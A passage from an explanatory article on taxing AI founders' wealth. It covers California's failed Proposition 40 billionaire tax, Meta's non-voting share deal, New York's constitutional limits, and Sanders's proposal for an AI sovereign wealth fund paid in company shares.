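| One-time 5% wealth tax | $795m, including $500m of wealth tax | $18.1bn |
| 2% wealth tax every year | $318m, including $200m of wealth tax | $14.2bn |

The one-time tax costs the founder slightly more than a year's growth. The yearly tax takes about $3.7 billion over ten years, including the income tax on the sales, although it looks much lighter at first. The founder would have paid roughly the same amount by selling everything on the first day. Under the yearly tax, the founder still ends the decade 42 per cent richer.

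A founder who sold the $19.7 billion holding after ten years would still owe $7.3 billion in income tax, but if the founder dies before selling, nobody ever pays that tax. Borrowing makes little difference. If the founder had borrowed $50 million a year at 5 per cent, the heirs could repay the debt of about $630 million by selling 3 per cent of the shares.

The federal estate tax could raise even more than the lost income tax, because it takes 40 per cent of what a person leaves above a $15 million exemption. But rich families reduce it with trusts and gifts to charity. A wealth tax is harder to postpone, but the founder would owe the 2 per cent even in a year when the shares lost half their value.

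### What Proposition 40 would have done

Proposition 40, the measure on California's ballot, applied to people with a net worth of at least $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The rate was 5 per cent of the whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion, and was phased in between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. Someone with $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5 per cent, or $26 million, and someone with $1.1 billion the full 5 per cent, or $55 million. Within that range, each extra $1 million of wealth would have added more than $500,000 to the tax.

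Whether a person owed the tax depended on where they lived on 1 January, so someone who left in February would still have had to pay. The amount depended on their wealth on 31 December. Directly owned property was excluded, as were most pensions and retirement accounts. Money promised to charity was also excluded, but only if the promise was legally binding and dated from before mid-October 2025. The Anthropic founders' promise to give away most of their wealth would have reduced their bills only if it met both conditions.

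Under the text, shares in listed companies were valued at their market price. For a private company, the formula was book value (assets minus debts in the accounts) plus 7.5 times the average yearly profit over three years, with an average loss counted as zero. A company with a book value of $20 billion and an average profit of $2 billion would be valued at $35 billion. The formula would badly undervalue a fast-growing company with losses, so the value normally couldn't be lower than that of any share sale in the previous two years. OpenAI's owners would have had to start from the $852 billion valuation that investors agreed to in March, and could have argued for a lower one only with "clear and convincing evidence".

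The rule on votes caused the most alarm in Silicon Valley. If a founder held shares with extra votes in a private company, the text presumed that the founder's stake in the company was at least as large as their share of the votes. Ma quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, on a founder with 3 per cent of the shares and 30 per cent of the votes. If the company were worth $10 billion, the founder's real stake would be $300 million, too little to be taxed. Under the presumption, the founder would be treated as owning $3 billion and would owe $150 million, half the real stake. The founder could have challenged the presumption with a certified appraisal, but would have had the burden of proof.

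The presumption is in the section on assets that do not trade publicly, so it appears not to apply to listed companies. But the Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of the measure, assumed that it would apply to many of those companies' founders. That reading is possible because supervoting shares usually aren't publicly traded, even when the company's other shares are. A court would probably have had to decide whether the presumption applied.

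Billionaires could pay in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5 per cent a year on the unpaid balance. On a $500 million bill, the charge would have added about $75 million. Those with mostly private shares could instead put private shares in a deferral account if the tax came to more than all their publicly traded assets. They would then pay 5 per cent of whatever they later took out, and would owe nothing on those shares if the company failed.

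The measure reserved 90 per cent of the money left after running costs for health care, and the rest for education and food assistance. The union behind it wanted to make up for federal cuts to Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes.

Nobody could be sure how much the tax would raise. The union estimated $100 billion. According to Sophie Bandarkar in Jacobin's *Billionaires Always Want to Maintain Control* (2026), Saez and Zucman put California billionaires' wealth at about $2.3 trillion by the middle of the year, and 5 per cent of that is $115 billion. In *Proposition 40* (2026), the state's official analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office expected "tens of billions of dollars" over several years, and a loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax if some billionaires left or rearranged their affairs.

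CalTax, a taxpayers' association that opposed the measure, cited a loss of $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion a year. Bandarkar reports that billionaires pay about 0.2 per cent of their wealth in state income tax each year, or some $4.6 billion. If that is right, the state would have to lose between three-quarters and nearly all of that revenue to reach CalTax's range. The opponents' estimate may assume that billionaires pay more than Saez and Zucman found. Even so, a yearly loss of $4.49 billion would take more than 20 years to cancel out $100 billion, but less than seven to cancel out $30 billion. Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026) repeats the $30 billion figure, the low revenue estimate, from CBS News.

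### The vote

Opponents won by 53 per cent to 47. Bandarkar puts their spending at $378.4 million, against $33.5 million for the supporters. That is about $65 for each vote against the tax and $6.50 for each vote in favour, based on the 9 November count in Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Inquisitr cites newspaper totals of $389 million and nearly $425 million for the opponents. The Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million and backed two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, either of which could have cancelled the tax if it had won more votes than the tax did.

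Baig (2026), in *Prop. 40's failure points to the tax California already pays*, blames the measure's defeat on that money and the fears it was used to spread. The measure let the legislature amend the tax by a two-thirds vote, provided the change furthered the measure's purposes. Opponents' advertisements claimed that politicians would use this clause to target ordinary people's retirement accounts, though the measure exempted most of them. That same week, Klein and Glazer also warned of a danger to retirement savings, but they were referring to the share sales.

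Campaign spending doesn't fully explain the tax's defeat. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's medical association and one of its main teachers' unions opposed the tax, while Bernie Sanders and the state Democratic Party supported it. Inquisitr reports that Planned Parenthood's California affiliates objected to a one-off tax that would pay only for certain health programmes. Voters also seem to have distinguished between kinds of tax. *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) reports that they approved a tax on high incomes in the same election. The wealth tax lost by six points after its opponents spent eleven times as much as its supporters, which suggests considerable support but can't show how an evenly funded campaign would have ended.

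LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that the union plans to try again in 2028. Proposition 42 could make that much harder, because it would ban new state taxes on personal property, including shares. It was ahead during the count, but its final result is unconfirmed.

### Zuckerberg's new shares

Bandarkar points to a deal Meta disclosed in October. Mark Zuckerberg had told the board that he was considering leaving California because of the tax, and that employees would notice. Meta then agreed to create a class of non-voting shares and distribute them to every shareholder in January 2027. In return, Zuckerberg promised to stay in the state for at least eight years and keep his $1 salary.

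Suppose Meta gives each shareholder one new non-voting share for every share they already have. Each share is then worth about half as much, and half of Zuckerberg's wealth is in non-voting shares. He can sell those to pay a tax bill and keep all his voting power. Bandarkar concludes that billionaires can turn their wealth into cash when they need to, and that they care more about control than about money.

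Common Dreams' *'This Is Huge,' Economist Says as Filing Shows Zuckerberg Getting Ready* (2026) quotes Zucman, who saw the filing as proof that the campaign was working. The filing weakens the claim that founders of listed companies can't pay the tax without losing control of them. But the deal that Meta's board negotiated also lets Zuckerberg keep control indefinitely while owning less and less of the company, which critics of supervoting shares are unlikely to see as a success. Although the tax failed, the new shares will still let Meta raise money for AI without diluting Zuckerberg's votes.

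Moving in October would not have exempted Zuckerberg from this tax unless a court had changed the January date, but it might have protected him from a later one.

### New York

Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that New York state lawmakers passed Mayor Mamdani's tax on second homes in New York City worth more than $5 million. The tax does not apply to shares.

Taxing the shares themselves would be harder in New York than in California, because New York's constitution bars the state from taxing intangible property, including shares, based on its value. Two successively elected legislatures would have to approve an amendment before voters could decide on it. If the legislature that takes office in January started the process, the earliest possible vote would be in 2029.

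Since 2020 some Democratic legislators have tried to get round the ban by taxing billionaires' gains as income every year, as if they had sold everything on 31 December. If a $10 billion stake grew by $700 million, the owner would owe about $76 million at the state's top rate of 10.9 per cent. The proposal has not become law, and its current status in the legislature is unconfirmed. Opponents could argue in court that it is really a property tax. Klein and Glazer's call for New York to go first would therefore require the state either to amend its constitution or to pass a tax that the courts might strike down.

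### How a listing helps the tax collector

An IPO makes wealth easier to tax because it gives the shares a regularly updated market price and lets the owner sell some to pay the tax. Proposition 40 would also have treated founders more strictly after their company listed.

| | Founder of a listed company | Founder of a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | Market price on 31 December | Formula, or the price in a recent share sale |
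| Size of the stake | Shares held | Presumed no smaller than the founder's share of the votes |
| Ways to delay payment | Five instalments | Five instalments, or a deferral account in some cases |

Anyone whose wealth was mainly in listed shares effectively could not use the deferral account, because a 5 per cent tax can't exceed the value of the shares it falls on.

Anthropic listed six weeks before the valuation date. Each founder kept about 237 million shares, worth $28.7 billion at the 3 December price. If the tax had passed, a founder who lived in California on 1 January would have owed about $1.43 billion on those shares at that price. The first instalment, $287 million, would have been due in April, a month before the founders could sell more shares under the lock-up. Each founder had roughly $176 million left from IPO sales after income tax, so they would have had to find the rest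 elsewhere, probably by borrowing.

If Congress had blocked the listing, the tax would normally have been based on the $965 billion at which private investors valued Anthropic in May. A founder with about 2 per cent of the company would have owed a little under $1 billion. Klein and Glazer's two demands work against each other, because the block would have cut each founder's tax bill by about a third and might have let them defer much of it for years.

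A market price is convenient but can be a poor guide to what shares are worth. At Anthropic's lowest price in November, the same founder would have owed $875 million instead of $1.43 billion. The Tax Foundation also pointed out that founders who sold shares to pay the tax might drive the price down after the tax authorities had set the bill. If the price halved before they paid, the 5 per cent tax would take 10 per cent of the shares' reduced value.

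### Departures and start-ups

Jacobin's *The Rise of the Billionaire Lobby* (2026) reports that Brin, his fellow Google co-founder Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel were hurrying to move assets out of California by December 2025, before the vote. The union had announced its plan that October, which gave people about ten weeks to leave before the January date. The California Budget Center thought the date would reduce the risk of departures, but also that opponents would probably challenge it in court.

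Research on whether rich people move to avoid taxes offers some support to both sides. Cristobal Young, Charles Varner and colleagues found that about 2.4 per cent of Americans earning at least $1 million a year moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the whole population. Most people at that income have businesses, families and clients where they live. Billionaires are more mobile. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found that people on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans tended to leave states with estate taxes, especially as they aged. Even so, most states would have gained more from an estate tax than they would have lost in income tax from billionaires who left.

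Yearly wealth taxes appear to have a modest effect on how many very wealthy people live in Scandinavian countries. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues estimated that raising the top rate by one percentage point reduced their number by about 2 per cent in the long run. An American state could lose more people, because moving from California to Nevada is easier than moving from Sweden to another country.

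A one-time tax based on a past address gives people little reason to leave if they believe it will happen only once. Friedberg didn't believe that, and the union's plan to return in 2028 is unlikely to reassure others who share his doubt.

Hidden wealth may be a bigger problem than wealthy people moving away. In Switzerland, where cantons set their own wealth taxes, Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43 per cent within six years. Moving accounted for about a quarter of the effect. Much of the rest seemed to be wealth that people had previously been able to leave undeclared because Swiss banks did not report it to the tax authorities. Large holdings in listed American companies are difficult to hide this way, which is another reason a listing helps. Many European governments have abolished their wealth taxes,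 and the number of rich countries with a general wealth tax fell from twelve in 1990 to four in 2017, according to the OECD.

Founders complained mainly about how the tax would affect private companies. Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the defence company Anduril, said it would make founders sell large parts of their businesses if the shares rose in value before the company made a profit. The deferral account addresses much of this problem, but only for people whose listed assets are worth less than the tax. Ma reports that even Ro Khanna, a California congressman who supported the measure, did not want it to apply to voting shares or stakes that owners couldn't easily sell.

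A founder of a listed company would usually lose little control. Covering the tax, and the income tax on the shares sold to pay it, would take about 8 per cent of the founder's shares. A founder with 10 per cent of a company and ten votes a share would go from 52.6 per cent of the votes to 50.3 per cent, still a majority. A second tax of the same size would end that majority. The Tax Foundation estimated that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and has no extra votes, would have owed $8.5 billion on a $170 billion stake. Huang told reporters he was "perfectly fine" with the tax.

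It is less clear whether wealth taxes hold back young companies. In Norway, which has had a wealth tax for more than a century, Janis Berzins, Øyvind Bøhren and Bogdan Stacescu found that private companies grew more slowly when their owners had to take money out to pay the tax. Marie Bjørneby, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed found that firms whose owners paid more wealth tax employed more people, probably because Norway undervalued private businesses when taxing them, which encouraged owners to keep money in them. Both studies mostly concern firms far smaller than OpenAI, and neither tested a tax that starts at $1 billion. Proposition 40 would have applied to a few hundred people at most, but it might have influenced where ambitious founders chose to live.

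### Those who want more than a wealth tax

Some writers on the left support wealth taxes but doubt that they address the cause of concentrated wealth. Marquis, a Cambridge professor, argues that wealth will stay concentrated until governments confront the power of large companies. In *Taxing Wealth Makes Sense, But It Won’t Fix Our Economy*, the economist Mariana Mazzucato (2026) distinguishes redistribution, which corrects the distribution of wealth afterwards, from "pre-distribution", which shapes who gains in the first place. For Anthropic, pre-distribution could have meant the public owning shares when the company was worth $4 billion, instead of the government taxing the founders once it was worth more than $1 trillion.

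The example of the $10 billion stake partly supports them. A founder who pays 5 per cent once is richer than before within two years and keeps control of the company. But a yearly tax at a higher rate would gradually reduce both the founder's fortune and voting power, so the criticism applies more to the tax California considered than to wealth taxes in general.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also supported taxing AI fortunes, though he would be among those paying. In a January essay that Axios quotes, he made what he called "a pragmatic argument" that if billionaires didn't support a good version of such a tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". This appeal to self-interest could justify a tax on incomes or realised gains as easily as one on shares. It also leaves open who decides which version is good, and the $378 million campaign in California shows how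 much billionaires can spend to influence that decision.

On the day Anthropic listed, campaigners called for a tax and warned that untaxed wealth from AI listings would "enshrine billionaire insiders", according to Common Dreams. By then it was too late to block Anthropic's offering, but a government can tax shares years after an IPO.

### Sanders's tax in shares

Sanders proposed a much larger transfer on 18 June. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares instead of cash. A public fund would own half of each company, hold seats on its board and have a duty to pay money out to the public. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the idea, valued the stake at $7 trillion. Paying taxes in goods has a precedent in a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland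 collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds.

Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares. To give the fund half the company, Anthropic would issue another 13.4 billion and receive nothing for them. The company would be worth the same as before, so a $121 share would fall to about $60. Each founder would lose around $14 billion. Every other shareholder would also lose half the value of their shares, including people who had paid $83 in the IPO and the worker from January, whose $116 of Anthropic shares would fall to $58.

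This tax takes half of a company's shares, so it needs neither a stock market price nor a founder with cash. It would work even if OpenAI stayed private, so it fits Klein and Glazer's block better than a tax on billionaires' net worth does. But it would also hit retirement savers, whom they wanted to protect. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together are worth about $4 trillion, so a $7 trillion stake suggests that the bill would reach some of the technology companies already in savers' funds. If it took half of Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, the worker would lose about $5,500 of the $11,000 she holds in them.

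In return, she would share in the fund, whose $7 trillion comes to about $20,000 for every American. That is more than three times her loss, and a large gain for people with no savings. However, she couldn't sell her part of the fund, and its value would depend on the same companies. A 30 per cent fall in AI shares would cost the fund about $6,000 a person, close to the $6,500 she already stands to lose in her retirement account. People who had never owned shares would also depend on the industry, without having chosen to.

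The public would get the shares for free, so people wouldn't lose money they had paid in. The danger would come once households relied on the payments or the government had borrowed against the fund, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest it could. The fund also couldn't sell its shares quickly. Even if it made a sale as large as Anthropic's record IPO every month, it would need about seven years to sell $7 trillion of shares.

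Half-ownership would also give the government a financial reason to protect the profits of the AI companies it is supposed to regulate. A safety rule that delayed a new model could reduce the public's payments. Sanders's bill would put the shares under an independent commission modelled on the Federal Reserve, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that its board seats would let it block decisions that harmed the public. They prefer this to the voluntary arrangement that President Trump and Sam Altman have discussed, because they fear it would give the public a share of the profits but no votes. A commission could resist pressure from a president, but it might find it harder to resist millions of people who wanted higher payments.
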